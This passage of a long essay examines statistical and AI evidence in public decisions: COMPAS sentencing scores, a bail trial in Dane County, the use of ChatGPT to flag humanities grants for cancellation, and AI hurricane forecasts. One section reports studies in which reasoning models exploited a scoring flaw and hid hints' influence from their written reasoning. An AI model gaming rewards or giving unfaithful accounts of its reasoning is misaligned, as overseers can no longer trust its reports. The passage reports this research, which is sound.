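But the program uses these facts to place him in a group of people with similar answers, and the score does not distinguish him from the rest of that group. In the corrections department's own example, someone who is young and unemployed, was first arrested at an early age and has failed under supervision will get a medium or high score for violence, even if that person has never committed a violent offense.

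Schmidt and colleagues conclude in *Bare statistical evidence and the legitimacy of software-based judicial decisions* that COMPAS scores are bare statistical evidence. They apply Smith's test of normic support. If a man with a high score never reoffends, nothing needs explaining, because some people with high scores never do. They contrast the score with the testimony of a mother who is close to her son and says that for years he has been taking harder drugs, becoming less reliable and getting into more trouble with the law. If he suddenly stopped committing crimes, we would want an explanation, such as that he had become religious or started a stable relationship.

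I expect most readers to find the mother's evidence more personal, but much of what she describes could also be an answer on a questionnaire. If a man with twelve arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole suddenly stopped offending, we would probably want an explanation for that too. The record may therefore give some normic support to the prediction, even if the score does not. The mother can also explain how the facts fit together and answer questions about them, whereas a bar chart leaves all this out. So whether a judge has only bare statistics may depend less on whether software processed the record than on how much of it the judge sees.

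Schmidt and colleagues think some evidence from software is individualized rather than bare. In discussing Martell Chubbs's DNA, they argue that a match can count as individualized if the best explanation for it is that the suspect left the DNA. They limit this to cases where a coincidental match would be extraordinary. They name no exact threshold, but they would treat the match as bare if the probability that the suspect was the source were only 95 percent.

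COMPAS cannot qualify in this way, because a crime Loomis has not yet committed cannot explain his score today. But Schmidt and colleagues point out that evidence can give normic support to a claim that does not explain it. In their example, someone sees Nancy engrossed in a book at a café at 11:45. Her being there at noon does not explain the sighting, but staying would be more normal than leaving. They therefore accept that predictions can be individualized, and that software might one day make such predictions.

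### A crime that has not happened yet

A judge who asks how likely Loomis is to reoffend, like a judge at a bail hearing, wants to know a probability, not what he did. If "high risk" just means that people with similar answers often commit new crimes, group data can establish it directly, and the usual objection that the evidence shows only a probability does not apply.

It returns when the judge uses the risk to justify a harsher sentence. Schmidt and colleagues argue that this requires evidence that *this* person will reoffend, not just that someone like him will. That may be too much to ask, since nobody can know what Loomis will do in two years. Still, the judge should be clear about which of these claims the score supports.

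In *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law* (2021), Jorgensen cites an independent audit of COMPAS scores for people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Only 61 percent of the predictions that someone would be arrested again within two years were right. For predictions of violent crime, the figure was 20 percent. A high violence score may be good evidence that someone is riskier than average, but the prediction that he will commit a violent crime is usually wrong. A 20 percent risk might justify closer supervision, which is a relatively light burden, without justifying years in prison.

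Overall accuracy also doesn't show how errors are distributed between groups. In figures Jorgensen reports from a later study, COMPAS was right about 65 percent of the time for Black defendants and 66 percent for white defendants. But its false positive rate, the share of defendants who did not reoffend but were flagged as likely to, was 40 percent for Black defendants and 25 percent for white defendants. The benefits officer's 95 percent could conceal a similar difference.

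Wasserman's objection to ignoring a person's capacity to act differently from others is more convincing here than in the prison yard, because the data came from other people's choices and Loomis had not yet chosen whether to commit another crime. The Wisconsin court recognized that predicting a person's risk cannot help set any part of a sentence meant only as deserved punishment, because future risk does not affect how much punishment he deserves for what he has already done.

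### What individual treatment protects

Jorgensen, who compared eyewitnesses with group statistics in earlier work under the name Bolinger, asks what interest people have in being "treated as an individual". She doubts it is an interest in personalized decisions. An algorithm can fit a sentence to someone's characteristics more finely than a judge using broad categories, and the result may be worse for that person. Some philosophers say instead that the state must presume each citizen to be law-abiding until their own conduct shows otherwise. But this does not explain what could be wrong with using a score after a conviction, as in Loomis's case.

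Jorgensen proposes that the demand protects a fair distribution of the law's benefits and burdens. A lower crime rate benefits the public, but this alone does not justify giving one man a longer sentence because other people with similar records committed crimes. The procedure must also be justifiable to him. She thinks a factor may count against people in criminal law only if they can deliberately control it and can find out that it counts. If its use still imposes extra burdens that they cannot avoid, the benefits to those same people must outweigh the burdens.

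By this standard, COMPAS has serious problems. Loomis could not choose his gender, and Northpointe did not disclose how it weighed his answers. *Supervising Automated Decisions* adds that the fullest version of the assessment considers whether a defendant's biological parents raised him and whether they separated.

The chapter compares this with a questionnaire that doctors use to estimate whether a patient will misuse opioid painkillers. A woman gets a higher score if someone sexually abused her before adolescence. The questionnaire's author intended it to identify patients who needed closer observation, but some doctors have used it to deny treatment. Even if the correlation is real, a doctor may then leave a woman in pain because someone else abused her.

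One objection to disclosing the factors is that people will game them. Jorgensen replies that this is a problem only if people can easily change a factor without changing their real risk. If police treated large purchases of ammonium nitrate fertilizer as a warning sign, would-be bombers might avoid buying it, but they would also find it harder to make a bomb.

Her conditions reduce accuracy. She reports that a crude formula using only birthdate and number of prior convictions outperformed COMPAS, which draws on up to 137 features. This is a good argument against secrecy, because such a simple formula is easy to publish. But nobody can control their age, so her conditions would exclude one of the formula's two inputs too. She doubts that a tool limited to acceptable factors would predict street crime well enough to be worth using. She is more hopeful about financial crime, where each offense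 tends to have more victims and extra scrutiny does less harm to the people scrutinized.

Jorgensen's conditions would also apply to judges who use no software, such as the one in Chiao's imagined bail hearing, who counts age, sex and lack of a steady job against the arrestee. She criticizes cash bail on similar grounds, because its worst effects fall on people too poor to pay.

### Loans and eye tests

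Philosophers have also extended the case against bare statistics from punishment to decisions about who gets loans and medical care. Suppose a bank has decided to lend to anyone with a full-time job, but has lost its employment records because a computer was damaged. It uses an algorithm that predicts with 95 percent accuracy, from education and other characteristics, whether an applicant has such a job. Applicants are still entitled to the loan because they have a job, not because they probably have one. So the bank should approve a loan only if it is justified in believing that the applicant has a job. If bare statistics cannot justify that belief, the prediction alone is not enough. Buchak argues that blaming somebody requires settling what they did, and this argument applies the same point to deciding what somebody is owed.

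One objection is that we should want as many correct decisions as possible. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher ask whether you would rather your children lived under a legal system that uses evidence philosophers approve of or one that convicts fewer innocent people. They would choose the more accurate one.

Defenders of the allocation argument can reply that refusing someone a benefit expresses a judgment about what that person deserves, and that this judgment is legitimate only if it has the right evidence as well as good average results. They can still let greater accuracy or efficiency outweigh this requirement, provided the institution openly explains why the gain is worth it.

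An absolute ban on decisions based on statistics would be hard to accept because it would rule out some medical screening, even if that screening saved many people's sight. In one example, a country with too few eye specialists uses software to check photographs of diabetic patients' retinas for a disease that can cause blindness. The software is as accurate as human experts. Only two in ten patients whose photographs resemble Harry's have the disease, so the software classifies him as healthy and a clinic tells him to come back in a year.

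If Harry has been treated badly, the problem seems more likely to be the threshold than the use of statistics. A 20 percent chance of a disease that can blind him is high. If missing a case is nine times as bad as an unnecessary examination, the clinic should examine everyone whose risk is above 10 percent, including Harry. The disease itself also changes how the retina looks, so the photograph is not much like a bus company's market share. And one could say that Harry's entitlement to an examination depends on his risk, which the software is meant to measure.

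The bank's decision is different if the job itself matters, because the bank could ask for a payslip. The allocation argument is therefore most convincing when a benefit depends on an existing fact that an official could check at reasonable cost, as welfare payments often do.

### Testing discretion in Dane County

The Wisconsin court assumed that judges would know when to disregard a score, but research gives reasons to doubt this. In 2022, Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of such algorithms. He concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight expected of them, and that the policies make it easier for agencies to justify using flawed tools. He proposed requiring agencies to show evidence that their oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

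A randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested a different score at bail hearings. The Public Safety Assessment uses age and nine factors about criminal history to estimate the risk that an arrestee will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent one. It does not use race or gender. A fixed formula combines these estimates with other information, such as the county's tolerance for risk, to recommend either cash bail or a "signature bond", which releases the arrestee without a deposit.

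*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyzes interim data on 1,891 first arrests. The judge saw the assessment in a randomly chosen half of the cases. The researchers calculated the recommendation in every case, so they could see how often the judge agreed with it without having seen it.

| | Judge did not see the assessment | Judge saw the assessment |
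|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Both chose a signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Tool chose cash bail, judge chose a signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| Tool chose a signature bond, judge chose cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Agreement | 70% | 76% |

The assessment influenced the judge only slightly. Even after seeing it, the judge disagreed with it in about a quarter of cases, well above the 10 percent that the corrections department expected of staff using COMPAS. The judge was usually more lenient than the tool. The share of arrestees who got cash bail stayed at about 25 percent, while the tool recommended it for about 36 percent.

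The researchers wanted to know whether the judge's decisions improved, but when the judge sets cash bail, nobody can observe what the arrestee would have done on a signature bond. Random assignment helps because both halves of the trial should contain about the same share of people who would have misbehaved on one. If the judge gives fewer of these people signature bonds after seeing the assessment, the judge must be setting cash bail for correspondingly more of them. The same reasoning applies to people who would have behaved well. The researchers could therefore estimate how the assessment *changed* the number of mistakes without knowing the total.

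Neither the judge's overall error rate nor the rate of either kind of mistake changed significantly. The results were similar when cases where the tool recommended cash bail and cases where it did not were analyzed separately. So there was no clear sign that the assessment helped the judge recognize when to overrule it.

No case in the trial was decided by the tool alone, so the researchers could calculate only a range for how it would have performed. They still found that it would have set cash bail for substantially more people who would have stayed out of trouble than the judge did. For new violent crime, its overall error rate was also significantly higher than the judge's. Ben-Michael and colleagues report that a large language model also did worse than the judge, but the models available in 2024 were much weaker than today's.

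These comparisons are somewhat unfair to the tool. Its recommendation accounts for three risks, but the researchers scored it against one at a time. Only about 5 percent of the arrestees went on to commit a new violent crime, so a tool that recommends cash bail for more than a third of them will look too harsh by that measure. The overall error rate also gives a needless bail order the same weight as a violent crime by someone released. A county that gave more weight to preventing violence might judge the tool more favorably.

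The trial gives the Wisconsin court's reasoning mixed support. The judge often disagreed with the tool, and replacing the judge with it would apparently have made decisions worse. But the court also thought a score would help judges by giving them more information, and in Dane County it made no measurable difference. The data are unfinished and come from bail hearings in one county, so the findings may not apply to sentencing.

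Newer work suggests that the small effect was not unusual. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviews research on risk assessment in criminal justice and concludes that such tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. *Triage Score* (2026) uses another randomized trial of the Public Safety Assessment, in Utah, to evaluate the tool and try to improve it. The researchers had all the information the judges saw, including the affidavits in which police explain an arrest. They used generative AI to account for the details in these affidavits, which a score based on age and criminal history leaves out.

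### How predictable are judges?

Discretion is worth less if judges use it to apply crude rules of their own. In the Harris County study, after the researchers set aside the rulings they could not explain, the small decision trees matched at least 85 percent of the remaining rulings by 17 of the 21 magistrates.

Because refusals were so common, Manchanda and colleagues also report balanced accuracy, which averages a tree's accuracy on refusals with its accuracy on releases. A tree that always predicted refusal would score 50 percent. The tree for the magistrate they call Judge 4 scored 93 percent, so it had captured a real pattern.

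However, removing the cases that simple rules fail to predict makes a magistrate look more rule-bound. The excluded rulings made up about 18 percent of all cases. Before the researchers removed them, the best tree they found for Judge 4 matched only 66 percent of the rulings. Afterwards, a tree matched 92 percent.

The researchers treat all these cases as noise, although some seem to reflect individual judgment. For example, the database listed two cases under the same charge of family assault without recording severity. The magistrates' notes described very different levels of violence, and only the less violent defendant was released without cash bail.

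The study also suggests that magistrates' rules differ. Age was an important predictor for all 21, and being African American was among the leading predictors for 12. Models of two magistrates gave opposite predictions in 94 percent of cases where the defendant was 24 or younger. These results do not prove that any magistrate consciously relied on age or race, since a simple formula can predict a decision without describing how someone reached it. The study does not show whether the rulings were good, because the researchers had no data on what defendants did after release.

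Older research also suggests that people can rely too heavily on a few simple facts even when they have much more information. *Supervising Automated Decisions* describes a 1943 experiment in which university counselors predicted the grades of 162 new students. The counselors had each student's school rank, aptitude score, interviews and personality tests. A formula using only the rank and the aptitude score did slightly better. Those two facts accounted for 31 percent of the variation in the students' actual grades but 49 percent of the variation in the counselors' predictions. The counselors had given them too much weight and made little systematic use of the other information.

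Human review is therefore most useful when the reviewer has and uses relevant facts that the software lacks. The benefits officer has no such facts. Suppose 95 of every 100 recommendations to stop payments are right, and she rejects ten of them without any way to tell which are wrong. On average she will reverse 9.5 correct recommendations and 0.5 wrong ones, so her accuracy will fall from 95 to 86 percent. If she opens the claimant's file, she may find a reason to disagree.

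## Humanities grants cancelled with ChatGPT: when stated reasons do not support the decision

The benefits officer might seem better able to justify her decisions if her system gave a one-sentence reason for each recommendation. In April 2025, US officials canceled more than 1,400 humanities grants worth over $100 million, and many of the files contained such a reason, written by ChatGPT. Scholars and their associations sued. Judge Colleen McMahon ruled for them on May 7, 2026, in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (*American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*).

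### From spreadsheet to termination letter

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds research, teaching and museums. An application normally goes through a panel of experts, the agency's staff and a national council before the chairperson decides. In early 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding work related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice and "gender ideology". NEH staff went through the grants awarded since January 2021 and rated each one's connection to these subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable.

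In March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh arrived from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a unit that Trump had created in his executive office. Neither had managed grants before. To find more grants to cancel among those that the staff had rated "not applicable", Fox pasted each project's short description into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He instructed it to begin with yes or no and add a brief explanation, all in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI, and he admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. He and Cavanaugh did not read the applications.

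One grant supported a history of how the plastics industry persuaded American cities to rewrite their building and waste codes between 1950 and 1980. ChatGPT answered yes, on the grounds that the project showed how the industry had influenced officials to favor plastics, with effects on waste management and infrastructure codes. The answer ended with the tag "#DEI" and was about 50 percent over the character limit.

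Another grant was for discussions of Chinese American veterans' experiences from the Second World War to Afghanistan. ChatGPT answered yes because the project aimed to recognize these veterans' contributions. It answered no for a similar program in which veterans and other people in West Texas would discuss war literature, explaining that the program "focuses on veterans".

McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred what answer Fox wanted and gave it. That is possible, but she had no direct evidence for it, and ChatGPT did sometimes answer no. The wording of the question may be enough to explain the yes answers. Almost any humanities project relates in some way to a culture or a group of people, so asking whether it relates "at all" is likely to produce many false positives.

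Fox copied the answers into lists of grants, in a column headed "DEI Rationale", and sent the lists to the NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald. McDonald did not know that ChatGPT had written the rationales, and he later testified that he did not think AI was an appropriate tool for choosing grants to terminate. On April 1 he wrote to Fox that there was no justification for canceling a project if its rationale made clear that it had no DEI component. He added that the decision was Fox's. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation, and DOGE sent the termination letters under McDonald's name.

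The recipients did not see the ChatGPT sentences. One version of the letter told them that their grant no longer served the agency's needs and priorities, and that the NEH was redirecting its money to further the president's agenda. It also said that the grant "materially fails to comply" with its terms, although DOGE had not checked whether any recipient had broken them. On Smith's account of justified belief, this claim about compliance may be the worst in the letter, because it asserts a fact about each recipient without any evidence, statistical or otherwise.

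### What the judge decided

McMahon held the mass termination unlawful on three grounds.

- **Free speech.** NEH grants support the recipients' own expression, not the government's. Officials violated the First Amendment by canceling grants because they associated them with DEI, which the judge treated as a viewpoint, or with the Biden administration.
- **Equal protection.** Officials used race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, sex and sexual orientation to select grants, which violated the equal protection component of the Fifth Amendment.
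- **Lack of statutory authority.** Congress gave the power over NEH grants to the chairperson. It gave DOGE none, but DOGE made the decisions.

None of these grounds makes it unlawful for an agency to use AI. The government had argued that any viewpoint discrimination came from ChatGPT. McMahon answered that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument", and that when officials adopt an AI system's classifications, those classifications become the government's own. Agencies are therefore answerable for the output, much as they are for a report by their own staff.

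The judge ordered the government to rescind the letters and barred it from canceling the same grants again on similar grounds. She did not order it to pay the recipients. The NEH may still set new priorities for future grants, and may act against existing ones on "lawful and individualized grounds".

The lack of individual review also helped the recipients sue together, unlike the employees in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes*, whose local managers had made separate decisions. The government argued that a court would have to examine each NEH grant to decide whether the DEI label fit. McMahon replied that it "did not matter" whether the label was correct, because officials had applied one process to everyone and treated the label as a reason to terminate.

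The government appealed to the Second Circuit on July 6, 2026, according to Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, which covers the companion lawsuit. In August, McMahon ordered 2.5 percent of the grant money set aside for possible attorneys' fees and postponed the final decision on fees until the appeals are over. The case was still open in late August, when Clearinghouse last updated its docket.

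Similar disputes have reached other appeals courts. The government argues that recipients who lose grants have a contract claim, which only the Court of Federal Claims can hear. McMahon rejected this argument because the recipients were relying on the Constitution and on limits to DOGE's authority, not on their contracts. The Harvard Crimson's *Trump Administration Asks First Circuit to Reinstate Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026) reports that a government lawyer made the same argument to a skeptical panel in October, in a dispute over nearly $2.7 billion in research grants. But Law360's *7th Circ. Wary Of Reviving Bid To Block DEI Grant Cuts* reports that Seventh Circuit judges questioned whether such cuts were viewpoint discrimination, in an Illinois nonprofit's case about education grants. The free speech part of the NEH ruling may therefore be vulnerable on appeal, though the finding that DOGE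 lacked authority does not depend on it.

### The duty to give actual reasons

Under American administrative law, an agency must explain its decision, and a court judges the decision by the reasons the agency gave when it acted, not by better ones its lawyers think of later. This rule fits the ChatGPT sentences more closely than any of the three grounds do.

The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). A federal agency had dropped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars because it doubted the belts would do much good. It had not considered requiring airbags alone. The Supreme Court held that an agency must examine the relevant data and explain its action satisfactorily, and that it may not entirely ignore an important aspect of the problem.

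An explanation can meet that standard and still be false. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the commerce secretary said he was adding a citizenship question to the census to help enforce the Voting Rights Act. Documents showed that he had wanted the question from the start and had looked for another department to request it. The Supreme Court rejected his reason as contrived because the law requires "genuine justifications for important decisions", which courts and the public can examine.

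The government first produced 27 documents as its complete record of the terminations. None showed who had chosen the grants or how, and none mentioned ChatGPT. In December 2025 McMahon held that she could not apply the *State Farm* test to a record that left out the actual reasoning, and she ordered the government to produce the rest. It then produced about 3,700 more documents, which revealed the use of ChatGPT. In her final opinion she cited *Department of Commerce* to explain why she had needed them, writing that reviewing the decision without them would have been an "empty ritual".

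The recipients also claimed that canceling grants en masse without individual consideration was arbitrary, which would violate the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute behind the *State Farm* test. The judge did not decide this claim, because recent Supreme Court orders had made it doubtful that her court could hear it and winning it would have gained the recipients nothing more. The ruling therefore does not establish that each recipient was entitled to a reason specific to their own grant.

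### When a sentence is not a reason

The second premise of the argument against the benefits officer concerns AI recommendations that come without case-specific reasons. The NEH case shows why an agency cannot avoid this premise just by having the system write a sentence for every file.

The sentence about plastics may be true, but it does not support the decision because nothing in it concerns diversity, equity or inclusion. Anyone who read it with moderate care would have had to look for another reason or let the grant continue.

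Other sentences were at least relevant to the label, but there is little sign that they influenced anyone's decision. The government could not name a single grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's rationale. The judge in Dane County, by contrast, often disagreed with the risk assessment. In an email of April 1, McDonald pointed out that some of the rationales gave no ground for termination, but this made no difference to DOGE. If a decision stays the same after someone shows that the stated reason is mistaken, the decision probably did not depend on that reason.

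ChatGPT's yes or no probably mattered more than its explanation. Cavanaugh agreed that a grant related to DEI could not go on the list of grants to keep. But a no did not protect a grant. By the judge's count, officials canceled 1,057 grants because of the DEI label. They canceled roughly 400 others without that label and spared only about 40 of the grants awarded under Biden. McDonald could not explain why some grants had survived, including one to add entries on the Revolutionary era to an encyclopedia of Virginia.

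In some cases the sentence did match a reason that Fox defended under oath. One grant was for a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, in which a white mob killed Black people in Louisiana in 1873. ChatGPT explained that the film explored an event with a significant effect on Black civil rights. Fox agreed that this made it DEI because "It's focused on a singular race". This reason was specific to the grant and may well have guided the decision, but it was unconstitutional. The government can therefore have a genuine, case-specific reason for a decision it has no right to make.

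If the sentence in the benefits officer's case reads "Employer reported wages in March," she can check it against the payroll record, the claimant can deny it, and she can continue the payments if it is wrong. A sentence such as "Profile is consistent with ineligibility" only restates the recommendation. Even the sentence about wages doesn't protect the claimant if the officer would stop the payments whether or not it was true.

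### No accuracy to test

The NEH case is weak evidence about advice from a system that is usually right, because ChatGPT had no track record at this task. Nobody had compared its answers with experts' judgments, and without a definition of DEI nobody could say which were correct. The opinion lists some remarkable mistakes about grants, including one to restore a Dutch colonial house and one to preserve recordings of the Boston Pops. But the judge chose these examples to illustrate a point, so we cannot infer from them how often ChatGPT was wrong.

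A good track record would not have made the terminations lawful. Even if ChatGPT had agreed with a panel of experts on 98 percent of the grants, DOGE would have lacked authority over them, and canceling a grant for its viewpoint would have violated the First Amendment. Greater accuracy would only have helped officials find more of the grants they had no right to cancel on that basis.

To test whether accurate advice can justify a decision, we would need a case in which the right official asks a lawful question. For example, the NEH's statute allows the chairperson to impose certain penalties when a recipient substantially fails to carry out the purposes of a grant. If a system identified such recipients and had been right 95 percent of the time, the chairperson would be in much the same position as the benefits officer. Recipients must already file financial and project reports, so the chairperson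 could read a flagged recipient's reports before penalizing it.

### Do a model's explanations reflect its reasons?

Even if the officer's system gave relevant, specific explanations and she read them, she might still wonder whether they describe what actually produced the recommendation. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it does.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored a particular answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39 percent.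 The researchers also trained models in settings where they could earn points by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99 percent of cases, but in most settings their written reasoning mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, also from 2025, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked models yes-or-no questions about whether one thing was larger or earlier than another, then asked again with the two reversed. Sometimes a model gave the same answer to both questions, which cannot be right, and argued plausibly for it each time. The rate of such contradictions was 13 percent for GPT-4o mini and 7 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but only 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length first.

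The two results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet are compatible, since its reasoning was consistent on plain factual questions but usually left out an influence that would have looked bad in an explanation. For public decisions, the omissions are more worrying, because an agency needs to know about influences such as a claimant's ethnicity. All these models are well over a year old, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

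Both experiments studied reasoning that a model writes *before* its answer, where it can at least affect the answer. Fox's prompt required the answer first. A language model generates each word based on the words before it, and ChatGPT wrote its explanation after it had written yes or no. The reasoning in that explanation could have affected the answer only if ChatGPT had worked through the question beforehand, out of view. The opinion does not name the version of ChatGPT that Fox used.

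An unfaithful explanation can still be useful. If the system reports that an employer paid the claimant in March, the officer can check the payment, whatever triggered the flag. If the payment was made and makes the claimant ineligible, the officer has a good reason of her own for the decision. But she cannot conclude that nothing else influenced the system. She needs other evidence to rule out discrimination, or to decide how far to trust the recommendation when she cannot check the facts.

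### Officials rationalize too

Defenders of AI advice can reply that people are no better at giving the real reasons for their decisions. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings. Forty percent picked the pair on the far right and 12 percent the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, then secretly handed them the other photograph. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps, and many explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected.

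Government officials may also defend decisions with reasons they did not consider when making them. Fox defended several of ChatGPT's rationales in his deposition, but that does not show he had considered them when he canceled the grants. The commerce secretary's reason for the census question was worse than a rationalization, because the documents suggest he knew it was not his real reason.

This is a fair objection to rejecting AI explanations simply because they can be unfaithful. But American law does not simply trust officials' explanations. In *Department of Commerce*, the Supreme Court compared the secretary's account with the documents. In the NEH case, lawyers questioned Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald under oath and compared their answers with emails and spreadsheets. The duty to give actual reasons exists partly because officials rationalize, so it would be odd to relax it for a system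 with the same fault. French and EU law, however, differ from American law on what an agency must be able to explain.

AI also has an advantage over officials because it is easy to change a single fact in a prompt and see whether the answer changes. Chen and colleagues detected the influence of their hints this way. Nobody can run the same test on an official, who can't be put back in the same state of mind. Fox could have removed the words "Chinese American" from the description of the veterans' project and asked ChatGPT again. When a lawyer asked whether he had done anything to ensure that the way ChatGPT applied the term DEI would not discriminate by race, he answered no.

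## AI hurricane forecasts: public warnings from a model that gives no reasons

ChatGPT gave officials a reason for each grant but had no track record at the task, whereas AI weather models give no reasons but are regularly checked against what storms did. Public bodies already use these models when they warn people about hurricanes, and few people think such a warning wrongs anyone. If accurate advice without reasons could never justify a public decision, it would be wrong to rely on these models for hurricane warnings.

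### Predicting the next six hours

A traditional weather model starts with the current state of the atmosphere and solves the equations that govern its motion. A learned model starts with the same kind of data but doesn't solve those equations. Its developers train it on decades of past weather to predict each state of the atmosphere from the one before. Most developers use ERA5, a global reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

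FourCastNet, a learned model from the chipmaker Nvidia, takes in 20 variables, such as wind and pressure, at points all over the globe and predicts their values six hours later. It then treats that prediction as the current weather and predicts another six hours ahead, so a five-day forecast takes 20 steps. AIFS, the learned model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), uses the same procedure, according to Lang and Magnusson in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*.

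Once trained, learned models run at least 10,000 times as fast as the leading physics-based ones. Forecasters can therefore run large ensembles, which are sets of forecasts with slight variations. The share of an ensemble in which a storm hits a town is a rough estimate of the probability that it will. But learned models still depend on physics. According to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), their training data and starting conditions mostly come from ERA5 and ECMWF's physics-based system.

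James Franklin, a former branch chief at the US National Hurricane Center (NHC), told Michigan Public (2025) that AI models find patterns in past weather "in very subtle ways that a person could not extract on their own". In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says researchers are still working on ways to help forecasters understand why a model produced its answer. For now, a forecaster may see a storm's predicted track without knowing why the model produced it.

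### How good are the forecasts?

ECMWF began running AIFS alongside its physics-based model in February 2025. ECMWF (2025) reported that AIFS outperformed leading physics-based models on many measures, including tropical cyclone tracks, by up to 20 percent.

The NHC first used AI models in its daily work in the 2025 season, including one that it had helped Google DeepMind develop. After each season, the NHC compares every forecast with its best estimate of the storm's path and wind speed. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives these average errors for the Atlantic, with track errors in nautical miles and wind errors in knots. A nautical mile is about 15 percent longer than a mile, so a knot is about 15 percent faster than a mile per hour.

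| Forecast | Track, 1 day | Track, 3 days | Track, 5 days | Wind, 1 day | Wind, 3 days | Wind, 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official NHC forecast | 31 | 81 | 169 | 9 | 15 | 20 |
| Google DeepMind | 26 | 67 | 173 | 9 | 15 | 22 |
| ECMWF physics-based model | 38 | 103 | 175 | 15 | 30 | 35 |
| US global physics-based model (GFS) | 46 | 129 | 362 | 13 | 26 | 32 |
| US hurricane model (HAFS-A) | 45 | 107 | 180 | 11 | 16 | 22 |
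| Simple statistical baseline | 89 | 294 | 429 | 14 | 31 | 37 |

DeepMind's track forecasts were more accurate than the official ones up to four days ahead and slightly less accurate at five. Its wind forecasts were about as good as the official ones and far better than those of the two global physics-based models. In the eastern Pacific, its five-day track error was 87 nautical miles, compared with 112 for the official forecast, but its wind errors were larger at every range.

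The NHC's forecasters could consult DeepMind's model before issuing their own forecast, so these figures are not a comparison of people with AI. The figures also come from a single season. The five-day Atlantic averages cover only 59 forecasts, and DeepMind's model was not available for the first two storms.

Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports preliminary figures from Franklin for the season up to September 6. In those figures, DeepMind's track forecasts were again the best of any public model, and better than the NHC's own.

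In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found a similar strength in FGN, another DeepMind model, which predicted storm locations better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for about 90 percent of the 41 storms they scored from 2025. But FGN tended to underestimate the strongest winds. They measured wind against a gridded analysis of the atmosphere, whereas the NHC uses its own estimate for each storm, so the wind results are not directly comparable.

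### From a probability to an evacuation

Officials who receive a forecast must still decide what to do. Suppose that an evacuation costs C and prevents a loss of L if the storm comes. If they evacuate, they pay C whatever happens. If they do not, they lose L with probability p, which is pL on average. Evacuating is therefore better on average when pL is greater than C, or

p > C / L.

Theorists use the same rule to derive a standard of proof from the harm done by each of two mistakes. A needless evacuation costs C. Failing to evacuate when the storm comes costs L − C, because evacuating would have cost C anyway. Substituting these for the harms of a false conviction and a false acquittal in the earlier formula gives C / L again.

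Suppose 20,000 people live in an area that a storm surge might flood. Evacuating them would cost $20 million, including transport, lodging, lost work and road accidents. If the surge came, evacuating would save 40 lives, which officials value at $10 million each. L is then $400 million, and the threshold is 20/400, or 5 percent. Damage to houses does not count toward L, because the houses would flood whether or not people left.

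If the forecast gives a 10 percent chance of the surge, the officials should order an evacuation, even though nine out of ten such evacuations will prove unnecessary. Evacuating on all of 100 such forecasts would cost $2 billion and prevent about $4 billion in losses. An evacuation order can be right at a probability far too low to convict someone of a crime, because a false alarm costs so much less than a missed storm.

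The rule works only if the probabilities are reliable. The ensemble version of AIFS produces 51 forecasts (ECMWF, 2025). If the surge occurs in three of them, the estimated probability is 5.9 percent, and if it occurs in two, 3.9 percent. A single forecast could determine whether 20,000 people have to leave. Chalumeau and colleagues found that the spread of the AI ensembles they tested did not accurately reflect the uncertainty. Before using such a percentage, officials should know how often storms have struck when the ensemble gave a similar percentage.

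The best model for a decision also depends on the threshold for acting. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, compared forecasts of record-breaking weather over land in 2022. For every 100 local heat records, ECMWF's physics-based model predicted 53 and raised 99 false alarms. Aurora, a learned model from Microsoft, predicted 27 and raised 11 false alarms. If officials acted on every predicted record, the physics-based model would be more useful when acting cost less than about 23 percent of the loss it prevented, and Aurora would be more useful when it cost more. Evacuation thresholds can be as low as 5 percent, so a model that rarely raises false alarms may be the wrong choice.

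This difference may be partly fixable. Biegert and colleagues found that the models contained similar amounts of information about extremes and differed mainly in how readily they predicted them. Officials using Aurora might therefore anticipate more records by acting when its forecast comes close to a record.

### Why a warning seems to wrong nobody

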